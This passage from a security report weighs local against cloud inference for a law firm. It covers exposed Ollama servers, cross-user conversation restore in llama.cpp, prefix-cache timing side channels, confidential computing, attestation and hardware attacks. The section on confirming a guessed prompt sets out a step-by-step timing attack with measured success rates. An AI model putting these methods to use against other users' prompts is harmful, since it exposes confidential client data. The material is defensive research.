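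If several people need the model, the firm can put the server on a VPN and have it accept connections only from there. Internet scanners then can't find it. But everyone on the VPN can delete or replace the models, and so can malware on any of their laptops. The firm also has to keep the VPN software updated.

An authenticating proxy checks a login before it forwards a request to Ollama. It should use TLS, because otherwise the password crosses the network in readable form. The Nginx example in Ollama's FAQ has neither TLS nor a login, so copying it makes the server easier to find without protecting it. The firm also has to block direct access to port 11434, or strangers can bypass the proxy.

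A proxy can also limit what each person may do, for example by letting the lawyers chat but allowing only the developer to change the models. Kaspersky recommends short-lived tokens for each user instead of one shared API key. A thief with a valid token can still get in, and the proxy may have flaws, as LiteLLM's did. A login also doesn't stop one authorised user from learning about another's prompts.

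Updates fix flaws only once a patch exists, and they don't add a password. NewMaxx therefore recommends restricting access first and updating second. Moving Ollama to an unusual port, as Cisco suggests, avoids scans that check only the default port, but it shouldn't replace either measure.

The developer should test the result from outside the local network, for example by opening the server's public address and port on a phone with Wi-Fi turned off. If Ollama responds, a stranger's scanner can reach it too. The developer should then close the port, replace every key in the server's settings and delete any models that nobody recognises. Reinstalling all the models is safer, because an attacker may have altered one without changing its name.

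### Work that moves to the owner

With a cloud service, the provider patches the inference software and checks a credential on every request, so the law firm may never hear about a flaw like Bleeding Llama. If the firm runs its own server, somebody there has to notice a release that doesn't mention security, install it, restart the program and make sure that a new Docker command hasn't reopened the port. A laptop that accepts connections only from itself needs little of this work, but a shared or rented server needs it for as long as it runs. A small firm with nobody to do it may be safer with a competent provider.

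Providers can fail at this work too. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run models for others. The routing service OpenRouter dropped all three and made 125 endpoints ineligible for zero data retention. A law firm whose prompts went to one of those companies could not have patched or inspected the servers, and would have had to rely on someone else to discover the theft.

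## Separation between users of one inference server

A login on the law firm's server keeps strangers out, but everyone who logs in shares the same program, memory and cache. Authentication with a valid key establishes that someone may use the server, but authorisation is needed to determine whose data they may see. For example, two teams with keys to the same server may be acting for rival bidders for a company, and the second team must not see the first team's papers.

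### Another user's saved conversation

The llama.cpp server can save the state of a conversation, so a user can continue it later without the model reprocessing the whole text. The owner has to enable this feature by specifying a folder for the files.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the feature with two users who had different, valid API keys. The first user saved a conversation containing a random secret. The second user then asked the server to restore it, and the server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. The server checked that the second user's key was valid, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that user.

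To extract the text, the second user asked the model to continue the restored conversation. The answer contained the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen each repeated it in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 and Phi-4 in only one. Phi-4's low number comes from how that model continues a conversation. A server owner shouldn't count it as protection, because the server had already given the saved state to the wrong user.

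The flaw affects only servers that have several users and the saving feature switched on. The law firm can avoid it by leaving the feature off or by running a separate copy of the server for each team.

### Prompts left in memory and logs

Copies of a prompt may remain in a shared server's memory while other people use the program. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 12 users' sessions one after another on one server and then searched its memory. They found text from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 megabytes.

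They then changed the program to overwrite selected parts of its memory after use. This reduced the copies to 78 and the text to about 3.4 megabytes, but text from 11 of the 12 users remained, and one copy is enough to expose a user. The hard part is finding every place where the program puts a copy, not overwriting quickly, since clearing the model's stored results changed response times by less than 0.6%.

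If LM Studio's default logging is on, another copy remains on disk after the program stops.

The findings call for different kinds of access:

| What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Restores another user's saved conversation | a valid key and a network connection to the server |
| Uses response times to confirm a guessed prompt | a valid key and a network connection to the server |
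| Searches the server's memory for old prompts | a program running on the machine under the same login as the server |
| Reads prompts in LM Studio's log | a program running on the machine under the same login as the server |

A lawyer on the rival team who has only an API key therefore can't search the server's memory, unless a flaw such as Bleeding Llama sends its contents over the network. An administrator or an intruder on the server may be able to search it, and would find many users' prompts in one place. Restarting the server program every night would limit how many prompts build up.

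### Confirming a guessed prompt

A language model's results for each text token in a prompt depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin the same way can therefore share results up to the first difference. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps" and "The quick brown fox runs", which can share results for their first four words. "A quick brown fox jumps" can't share results with either, because its first word is different.

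If all users share one prefix cache, a fast response tells a user that somebody has recently sent the same opening. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the difference with 50 cached and 50 uncached requests for each model:

| Model | Time to first output, cached | Time to first output, uncached |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 318 ms | 2,998 ms |
| Nemotron | 20 ms | 786 ms |
| Qwen | 47 ms | 1,150 ms |
| Phi-4 | 35 ms | 980 ms |

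They repeated the test over the internet, between a home connection and a remote server. The average round trip took 78 milliseconds, but a simple cut-off time still separated every cached request from every uncached one. A steady delay slows both kinds equally, so only variation in the delay could hide the difference. That variation was about 2.4 milliseconds, far less than the smallest gap in the table. In simulations, the separation stayed perfect with variation of up to 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, which would mean a badly congested connection, a randomly chosen cached request was still faster than an uncached one at least 85% of the time.

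Suppose a lawyer on the rival team has a copy of the draft contract and wants to know whether colleagues are reviewing it. The firm's server runs Qwen, the contract tool puts the contract at the start of each prompt, and the draft takes as long to process as the prompts in the test.

1. The lawyer changes the first word of the draft, sends it and asks for a single text token in reply. Nobody else has sent this version, so the answer takes about 1,150 milliseconds.
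2. The lawyer sends the real draft. An answer after 47 milliseconds means that somebody else has recently sent it.
3. The lawyer can't check the result by sending the draft again, because the second request has itself put the draft in the cache.

A slow answer in the second step would prove little, because the server might have deleted the stored results to free memory, or the colleagues' prompt might begin with an instruction that the lawyer doesn't know about. A fast answer would show that someone is working on the draft, but not who it is or what they asked.

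### Why unknown text is harder

Finding out what the colleagues asked about the draft is much harder. The lawyer already knows the opening, so each new guess changes the response time only slightly. If the Qwen prompts had been 1,000 text tokens long, each token would account for about 1.1 milliseconds, which is less than the ordinary variation on the internet connection. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time from commercial services and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help, because the server caches every guess. The inference server vLLM also stores results in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block correctly to see any difference.

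The number of guesses is the other problem. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, prove a lower limit for an attacker who wants to be nearly certain of the answer:

number of guesses ≥ bits of uncertainty in the secret ÷ bits learned from each guess

A word chosen uniformly at random from a list of 50,000 has 15.6 bits of uncertainty, and a yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, so no method can reliably find the word in fewer than 16 tests. An attacker using the cache can test only one word at a time, which takes about 25,000 tests on average.

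Attackers can reduce the number of guesses they need by having a language model put the most likely candidates first. In tests by Yan and Zhang, the OptiLeak attack found 29% of sensitive text tokens on a Llama 3 server within 100 guesses each, and 82% within 10,000. But getting one token wrong ends the attack, because nothing after it will match. If the attacker has an independent 82% chance of finding each token, the chance of finding ten in a row is about 13%. A standard form with a blank for a client's name is therefore a much easier target than a freely written question.

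### Caches shared between customers of cloud services

The same problem affects unrelated customers of a cloud provider. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers by sending a long string of random letters from one account and a nearly identical string from another. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of those (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) one customer's prompt sped up the response to another customer's similar prompt.

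At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared results only within one customer's organisation, as their documentation said. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its model before the study came out.

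The nine providers where the test detected no caching may still have used it. DeepSeek did, but the test couldn't detect this from its response times. Gu and colleagues confirmed from the cache figures in DeepSeek's responses that it kept each user's cache separate.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI kept a separate cache for each organisation and Anthropic kept one for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, Claude's caches were separated only by organisation. Another law firm therefore can't test whether this firm has sent a contract to OpenAI, but the two teams within the firm can run this test on each other if they use the same organisation. With Anthropic, the firm can separate the teams' caches by giving each team its own workspace.

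A gateway can undo this separation if it forwards all its customers' requests with its own API key, because the provider then treats them as one customer with one cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly. When requests went through the routing service OpenRouter, all three providers shared caches between OpenRouter's customers. The sharing rate was 100% for Groq and 4.8% for OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

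Sun and colleagues found the same fault in all five open-source gateways they ran, including LiteLLM, when customers shared a provider key. None of the gateways assigned customers separate provider keys by default. Of the 28 popular models the researchers examined on OpenRouter, 12 had at least one route that leaked between accounts. One showed no leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. Anthropic allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a large gateway can't solve the problem by giving each customer one.

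These tests used reported token counts rather than timing. Providers charge less for cached text, so they often report how many text tokens came from the cache. In one test, the provider reported no cached tokens for the first customer's request and 1,408 for the second customer's identical request.

An exact count also makes it easier to recover unknown text. On one live gateway route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight secret words in a row, each from a known list of four. Working word by word left 32 candidates to test, instead of all 65,536 possible combinations. The researchers had planted the secret themselves, and words in real text aren't limited to four known options. Still, the count on that route was precise enough to reveal a single additional text token, which removes one of the obstacles that stopped the 2024 attempt.

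### One cache per user

The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate cache. A vLLM server can do this by adding a secret string, called a salt, to the label under which it stores the results. The same text from a user with a different salt then doesn't match the stored label. The firm's server should set the salt based on the person's login, because a lawyer who could choose the salt might use another team's.

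Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the speed benefit, because different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Prompts from AI agents share such openings more often. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of public instructions that Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode place before the user's request, and all were longer than 1,024 text tokens. With separate caches, the server must process the same instructions again for every user.

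In Yan and Zhang's tests with public prompts, separate caches made the first output 44–46% slower on a model with 14 billion parameters. On a smaller model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches.

A firm can avoid most of this cost by sharing only the public instructions and adding the salt where the private text begins. Sun and colleagues modelled this on 5,713 recorded requests and found that it raised costs by 1.7–2.5%.

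### Mirage and its limits

Yan and Zhang's own defence, Mirage, keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on response times when somebody appears to be guessing. It counts the different continuations that follow the same sensitive opening. The first gets a normal response. If a second follows quickly, Mirage starts delaying responses to prompts with that opening so that they look uncached. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would make the next few arrive in a telltale burst. After two quick guesses, the delays stop once about 138 seconds pass without another.

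On a server running Llama 3, an ordinary request for a sensitive prompt took 150 milliseconds to produce its first output, about the same as with no defence. During an attack, it took 418 milliseconds. Always delaying sensitive prompts would have made every legitimate user wait 417 milliseconds.

The table shows how often three published attacks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model, with up to 10,000 guesses for the first and last:

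| What the attack tries to recover | No defence | One cache per user | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text token of a secret, from 467 candidates | 92.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| A name and a medical condition, from 250,000 combinations | 59.4% | 0% | 0.4% |
| One sensitive text token | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which makes the timing clearer than it would be on a busy server. The figures measured without a defense are therefore probably higher than an attacker could expect in practice.

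Mirage can also misidentify colleagues as an attacker if many of them ask different questions about the same document. When all users shared a single allowance, it slowed 93% of legitimate requests from 25 milliseconds to 87. Giving each user a separate allowance removed these delays in a simulation.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) raises a more basic objection. When the server finds a prompt in its cache, it finishes the work sooner and starts on the next request earlier, even if it delays the reply. An attacker can send a guessed prompt with short, unrelated requests just before and after it, and watch when the later ones finish. On an idle server, a cached prompt of 1,024 text tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

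Sun and Xiao also replayed recorded traffic at up to half of a server's capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, the attacker answered "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was cached than when it wasn't, after one guess. Random delays worked as a defense only if they were at least about ten times as long as the time saved by caching.

Mirage deliberately passes the saved computing time on to other requests, so this method should work against it unless Mirage also delays the attacker's other requests. Sun and Xiao also prove that if users can't learn anything from each other's cached text, they can't get faster answers from it either, and only the provider benefits from the saved work. They recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other. Separate caches are the better choice for a law firm with two teams and a modest number of requests, because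 the extra computing costs little compared with a leak between rival bidders.

### Whether local inference guarantees privacy

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that running a model locally doesn't by itself keep prompts confidential. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, reach a similar conclusion about AI built into phones and computers. They argue that local inference determines where the computing happens, but not who may use the data, how long the device keeps it or what the AI does with it. The possible attackers they consider include other people who use the device, administrators, repair staff and malware.

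Many local machines have only one user. If the lawyer's laptop accepts connections only from itself, there is no second user to restore a saved conversation or time a shared cache, and no provider's staff to read the prompt. This rules out both network attacks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Malware running under the lawyer's login could still read old prompts, but it could probably open the contract too. The copies in those prompts matter most when the lawyer has deleted the original or never saved it on the laptop.

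This reply works less well against Chung and Badhe, because some of the problems they describe don't need a second user. A meeting assistant that runs entirely on a user's laptop may combine the calendar, emails and drafts to infer a fact that appears in none of them, and then put it in a message. A lawyer's AI assistant could reveal one client's plans this way in a letter to another client, even if nobody attacks the laptop.

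Chung and Badhe's evidence is limited, however, because they reviewed public documentation and didn't test the products. They assessed Apple's on-device models, Apple's private cloud, Google's Gemini Nano on Android, and Microsoft Recall, which saves and indexes snapshots of the screen. For all four, the documentation described only broad limits on which data the AI could use, so each scored one point out of three. A low score means that the documents don't demonstrate a stronger control, not that data leaked.

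Many users share the office server, so the firm still has to separate its teams from one another. A default installation may do this less well than a cloud account with one workspace per team.

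## Cloud inference that the operator cannot read

A law firm that can't run a good enough model in its own office can use a cloud server built so that its operator can't read what it processes. The firm then doesn't have to rely entirely on the provider's promises. This approach, called confidential computing, depends on features that Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and others build into their chips.

An ordinary inference server needs the prompt in readable form. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential inference, describes them as still impractical for large language models. Confidential computing lets the server decrypt the prompt, but only inside a part of the machine that the operator can't read.

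### Checking the server before sending the prompt

Suppose the firm's contract-review tool wants to send a draft agreement to such a server.

1. The server's processor isolates an area of memory. Software elsewhere on the machine can't read it, even if the cloud company's administrators control that software. A confidential GPU extends the protection to the graphics processor that runs the model.
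2. As software loads into the protected area, the hardware calculates a measurement, a fingerprint of that exact software. Any change to the software produces a different measurement.
3. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area. The tool sends a random number, and the hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key. This signed statement is the attestation.
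4. The tool checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches software it has decided to trust.
5. Only then does the tool encrypt the contract, using the key from the attestation.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the key prevents the operator from presenting a genuine attestation from one machine and receiving the contract on another. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that follows nearly the same steps with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system also signs every message and gives it a one-time number, so that nobody can alter or repeat it unnoticed.

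### What the client still has to trust

The client has to trust that the chip maker's hardware isolates memory as described and that the company has kept its signing keys secret.

It also has to trust the software. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the software copied every prompt to a file outside the protected area, the hardware would still sign a statement correctly identifying that software.

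Somebody therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its measurement matches. The operator can also list each version in a public log from which nobody can secretly remove entries. The log makes it hard to give one customer a special version without leaving evidence.

Most law firms will depend on outside researchers, auditors or perhaps AI agents to do this work. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a program of this kind with under a thousand lines, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but a complete inference server is much larger.

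### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known consumer system is Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design, in which the device encrypts each request for a small group of servers whose software matches an entry in a public log. The servers delete the request after answering, and they have no remote login or general-purpose logging that staff could use to read it.

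Apple also tries to stop an attacker who has compromised one server from choosing whose requests reach it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. The attacker would have to compromise much more of the system to reach a particular person's data.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, while continuing to use its own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers in Google's data centres combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google runs the buildings, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year.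 According to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026), Apple asks users for consent before sending their data to Google Cloud.

Outsiders can inspect much of this system. Apple commits to publishing each version of the server software within 90 days of logging it, but a device may trust a version before researchers have seen it. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the servers.

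Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in July 2026, in the program that prepares a server when it starts. An attacker who could supply the server's start-up configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect records of the server's inference activity to another machine. A function in the published source code that should have checked part of the configuration was empty. Inspection matters because attestation doesn't detect this kind of error when the faulty program is the one Apple published.

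Drinor Selmanaj found the Private Cloud Compute flaw CVE-2026-20685 with Apple's public research tools. Apple paid Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, a $150,000 reward (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). Researchers can't examine an ordinary AI provider's server software this way because the provider doesn't publish it.

Apple also had Ernst & Young audit its controls for setting up these servers. The report, included in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), covers May 2025 to April 2026. An audit like this can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it is not a search for programming errors.

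### Confidential GPUs for businesses

A business can rent similar hardware. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced an expansion of Google Cloud's confidential computing in June 2026. The expansion included a preview of protected virtual machines with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and open-source tools that encrypt prompts and answers between the client and the protected area. The law firm could run an open model on one of these machines without giving Google's administrators access to the contracts. The firm would still have to maintain the inference software and set up the attestation checks.

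Privatemode, from the German company Edgeless Systems, does more of this work for the customer. The company's *Launch of Privatemode AI* (2025) describes a chat app and an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a firm can connect its existing tools.

Privatemode customers still rely on Edgeless Systems' software unless someone independent has checked it. The company therefore goes too far when it says on its product page that customers don't need to trust it because the hardware prevents it from seeing prompts or answers. The choice of models is also narrower than at an ordinary provider. An early version of Privatemode offered only Llama 3.1 70B, and a firm can't put a closed model such as Claude on a rented machine without the developer's cooperation.

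### Hiding the prompt from the model's own servers

A provider may want to use ordinary GPUs while keeping its model secret from customers. Huang and colleagues propose Talaria, in which a protected virtual machine handles the readable text and the provider's unprotected GPUs do the heavy multiplication. The virtual machine disguises its numbers before sending them to the GPUs.

Let E be the numbers that represent the text at some stage, W the model's secret weights and M a random mask. The virtual machine sends E + M, and the GPU multiplies this by W:

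(E + M)W = EW + MW

The virtual machine then subtracts MW to get EW, the result it needs. To calculate MW without knowing W, it sends the GPU a fixed matrix B in advance and gets BW back. It makes each mask by mixing the rows of B in secret proportions S, so M = SB and MW = S(BW).

An attacker who studied the numbers sent to the GPU recovered 97.6% of the text tokens in prompts when no masks were used, and 1.3% when they were. The masks did not change the model's answers.

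However, the method as described seems to leak some information about E to the provider. B must have fewer rows than columns to keep the customer from working out W. This limits the possible masks, and the provider knows B. Suppose E is (5, 2), B is (1, 1) and the secret proportion is 100. The provider sees (105, 102) and can't work out either original number, but it can tell that the first is 3 larger than the second.

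Huang and colleagues themselves warn, in an appendix, against masks limited in this way. Three published attacks failed in their tests, but the tests don't rule out an attack designed to exploit this pattern.

Huang and colleagues tested Talaria's speed with 1 to 32 customers and answers of 100 text tokens. It responded faster than two other designs based on protected virtual machines, one of which gave every customer a separate copy of the model. The paper presents the timings as graphs, without an overall figure for the slowdown. Talaria's server can't process several customers' prompts together, so longer prompts delay the first word more than they would on an ordinary server. The system also doesn't protect against a provider that cheats.

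Splitting a model between the user's device and the cloud without protected hardware gives much weaker privacy. In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the device sends numbers instead of the written prompt, but the cloud can read those numbers after decrypting them. Talaria's test without masks suggests how much text such numbers can reveal. The device also sends each token of the answer back to the cloud for checking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no formal privacy guarantee.

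### Sealing a gateway with AEGIS

AEGIS, the design by Xie and colleagues, protects against a malicious gateway operator who controls the whole machine outside the protected area and all the machine's network traffic. It relies on the AI provider being honest.

A small program on the user's computer checks the gateway's attestation and sends nothing until the check passes. Some existing protected gateways let the client check only after it has sent the request, when the operator may already have the text.

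Only 851 lines of code handle the readable text. They pass the request to the provider and the answer back without changing either. The operator's ordinary software still handles logins, provider accounts and billing. It can name an approved provider but can't supply a new address, because the addresses are part of the measured software.

In tests, AEGIS blocked altered commands, misspelt package names, attacks with hidden triggers and searches for passwords. The delay was small compared with the roughly one second that a model took to answer:

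| Size of request | Median delay added |
|---|---|
| Small | 5.7 ms |
| 1 megabyte | 52 ms |
| 4 megabytes | 183 ms |

An unprotected version of the same gateway added 3.7 milliseconds to a small request, and the protection added 2.0 more. Starting a new session took another 12 milliseconds.

With AEGIS, the AI provider still receives the contract in readable form. The operator sees the customer's gateway credential by design. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels against the protected hardware.

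### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on protected areas in servers with current DDR5 memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between its processor and memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reports that two other attacks had appeared weeks earlier.

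Intel and AMD encrypt the protected memory, but the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted result. By observing these patterns, researchers recovered secret keys from both companies' systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. The machines were fully updated and officially trusted.

A stolen attestation key is more serious than one exposed prompt because its holder can sign false statements. Researchers used such keys to run AI programs outside the protected area while passing the checks for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. A client that accepts any genuine Intel or AMD machine could therefore encrypt a contract for a server that does not protect it.

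AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. SC Media reports that Intel plans no fix either.

This limit is reasonable for a chip maker but awkward for the law firm, which wants protection from a company that has physical access to the servers. Confidential computing still helps against a curious administrator who works remotely or an intruder who has broken into the provider's network, but it is much less convincing against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines.

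Apple, by contrast, includes physical attackers in its threat model. Its servers at Google use Intel's protection, but for components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a permanent list of approved hardware. A stolen Intel key alone should therefore not be enough to impersonate one of these servers.

Some attacks don't need physical access. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in how AMD processors check new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. An attacker could use the flaw to load malicious microcode on a machine with AMD's protection switched on. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, so a client should also reject attestations from machines that haven't installed it.

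### Stolen credentials and visible traffic

When the protection works, fewer companies can read the contract on its way to the model. A front server run by another company can forward the request without decrypting it. If an attacker changes the address in the tool's settings, the attacker's server can't produce the expected attestation, so the tool sends it nothing. AEGIS also withholds the credential until the check passes. The check works only if the attacker can't also change the expected measurement in the same settings file.

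None of this stops a thief who has already copied the firm's API key. The thief's program can check the server's attestation and send its own prompts, because attestation identifies only the server. The firm still needs a spending cap and a way to revoke the key. Attestation doesn't stop a thief with a stolen session cookie either. Private Cloud Compute reduces the danger by using single-use credentials and storing no conversations on its servers, but attestation doesn't give these protections to a business service that uses ordinary API keys.

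The size and timing of encrypted traffic also stay visible unless the service hides them separately. A gateway operator can exploit them more easily than an eavesdropper on a café's network, because every customer's traffic passes through the operator's machine. AEGIS removes some existing protection because it repackages the provider's answer and loses any padding in the encrypted records. Xie and colleagues suggest adding padding inside the protected area, where the operator couldn't switch it off, but their prototype doesn't do this.

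## Combining the risks into a security assessment

To choose between cloud and local deployment, a law firm has to compare different kinds of risk on one scale. Its API key can leak even if it checks the cloud server's attestation, and malware on a laptop can steal its contracts even if the model runs in the office. For a business decision, the most useful scale is the money the firm expects to lose in a year.

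### Finding the threats

The firm starts by listing its assets, possible attackers and entry points. The assets are the contracts, the correctness of the answers, the credentials, the firm's money and the service. The possible attackers include strangers on the café Wi-Fi, the provider's staff, burglars and the firm's own employees. The entry points are the places where an attacker could start, such as a laptop, the inference server's port, the cloud account's administration page, the VPN, a software package and the office door.

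STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, helps a firm find threats the lists have missed. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, and the firm checks each entry point for all six.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example at the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | poses as another person or server | a thief uses a lawyer's session cookie |
| Tampering | changes data or software | a gateway alters the advice on a contract |
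| Repudiation | acts without leaving proof of who did it | someone deletes a model using a key that the whole office shares |
| Information disclosure | reads something private | one team restores another team's saved conversation |
| Denial of service | makes the system unavailable | a thief uses up the account's quota |
| Elevation of privilege | gains more access than the owner allowed | a trainee gets the gateway's main provider key |

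The theft of an API key, for example, can fall under several headings. This overlap is harmless while the firm is looking for threats, but the firm must not count the same loss twice when it later combines the risks.

STRIDE is built around attackers, so the firm has to add events that don't need one, such as a power cut or a court order. STRIDE also doesn't rank threats.

### A published comparison of cloud and premises

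Moia and colleagues apply STRIDE to four systems: a company training a chatbot model on its premises, a chatbot on a user's device, an application in the cloud, and an agent split between a device and the cloud. For each threat, they give a severity score, the likely methods of attack and possible defences.

The comparison favours local inference on some points. An attacker usually needs physical access or malware to reach a model on a user's device, but anyone who knows the address of a model on an outside server can attack it. In the comparison, impersonation of a user scores 5.0 out of 10 on the device and 6.4 in the cloud.

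The choice between a cloud server and one on the premises is less clear. A company that runs a server on its own premises must buy, install and configure its own firewall, VPN, login system and request limits. A cloud company offers all of these ready-made, although the customer can still configure them badly or rely on unsafe defaults. Insiders threaten both, but more people have access in the cloud, and the customer can't find out who they are.

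Moia and colleagues' scores are their own judgements, and they assume that the system already has the weakness in question. Their detailed on-premises example covers training a model rather than running one, so it can't be compared item by item with the cloud application. They leave out business losses and don't measure how much the risks matter to a particular business, how well several defences work together, or what those defences cost.

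### Who is responsible for what

The most detailed official guidance on running an AI system is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their premises or in a private cloud, and it says it doesn't apply to those using a system that others have deployed. The law firm would therefore need it if it ran its own server, but not if it used a provider's API.

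NSA and its partners give operators a list of duties that is long for a firm with a small IT department. They tell operators to get a threat model from the system's developer, inspect downloaded models in a separate area before using them, patch promptly and hire outsiders to test the defences. They also tell operators to log inputs and outputs, and to be able to cut off all incoming connections in an emergency.

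Cloud providers bear more of the responsibility for security. In guidelines published with CISA in November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked providers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. A commentator quoted by Professional Security notes that this responsibility extends to users further down the supply chain.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* divides duties between developers and system operators. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code of Practice* (2025), developers must limit how fast users can query a model, and operators must justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented model. Both need a tested incident plan and cloud contracts that support the code. The UK government counts anyone who creates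 or adapts an AI model or system as a developer, so a firm that builds its own contract-review tool probably has both sets of duties.

Applied to the law firm, the guidance leads to roughly this division of work:

| Task | Provider's API | Rented server | Server on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the inference software | provider | firm | firm |
| Protect the building and hardware | provider | cloud company | firm |
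| Limit how fast users can send requests | provider | firm | firm |
| Secure laptops and staff logins | firm | firm | firm |
| Prepare for an incident | provider and firm | cloud company and firm | firm |

The US standards institute NIST is preparing a more general framework, the Cyber AI Profile. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. As of May, the roadmap in *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) still listed a public draft and a final version as upcoming. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

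*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's cybersecurity agency NCSC-IE, gives the most direct advice on choosing between cloud and local deployment. It recommends that organisations compare cloud, on-premises and open-weight options before buying, and document the trade-offs in cost, control, data location, security and maintenance. It also recommends checking how a supplier handles data, how quickly it reports incidents, and which other companies it relies on. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't include a method for weighing the results.

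### From a list to a yearly loss

The usual way to weigh them is to multiply three estimates for each threat and add up the results:

expected yearly loss = sum over all threats of (events per year × chance of success × loss per event)

Suppose the firm expects an API key to leak once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. A thief has a 50% chance of using the key before the firm revokes it, and a cap limits the bill to $6,000. The expected yearly loss is 0.2 × 50% × $6,000 = $600. In most years the firm would lose nothing, and about once a decade it would lose $6,000.

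Insurance claims are among the best evidence on the size of losses. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy-years (one policy-year is one customer insured for one year). The average claim in 2025 was $221,000. For ransomware, the average was $508,000 overall and $418,000 for law firms. A third of the ransomware victims had their business interrupted, and their claims were about three times as large. The largest interruption claim reached the customer's $5 million coverage limit, so the true loss was probably higher.

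The number of events per year is much harder to find. At-Bay publishes claim frequency only as an index, which rose from 100 in 2021 to 150 in 2025. Claims therefore became 50% more common, but the index doesn't give the percentage of firms that made one. Counts of exposed servers leave out those that aren't exposed, so they don't give a frequency either. A firm has to start with its own records and state explicitly what it guesses beyond them.

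### Why severity scores can't replace the estimate

Many security teams rank threats with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much technical damage results. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk".

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only base scores, which ignore how a particular organisation uses the software. A flaw in Ollama therefore has the same base score on a server open to the internet as on a laptop that accepts connections only from itself. If a vendor announces a flaw without details, NVD assumes the worst case and scores it 10, so a high score can also mean that little is known about the flaw.

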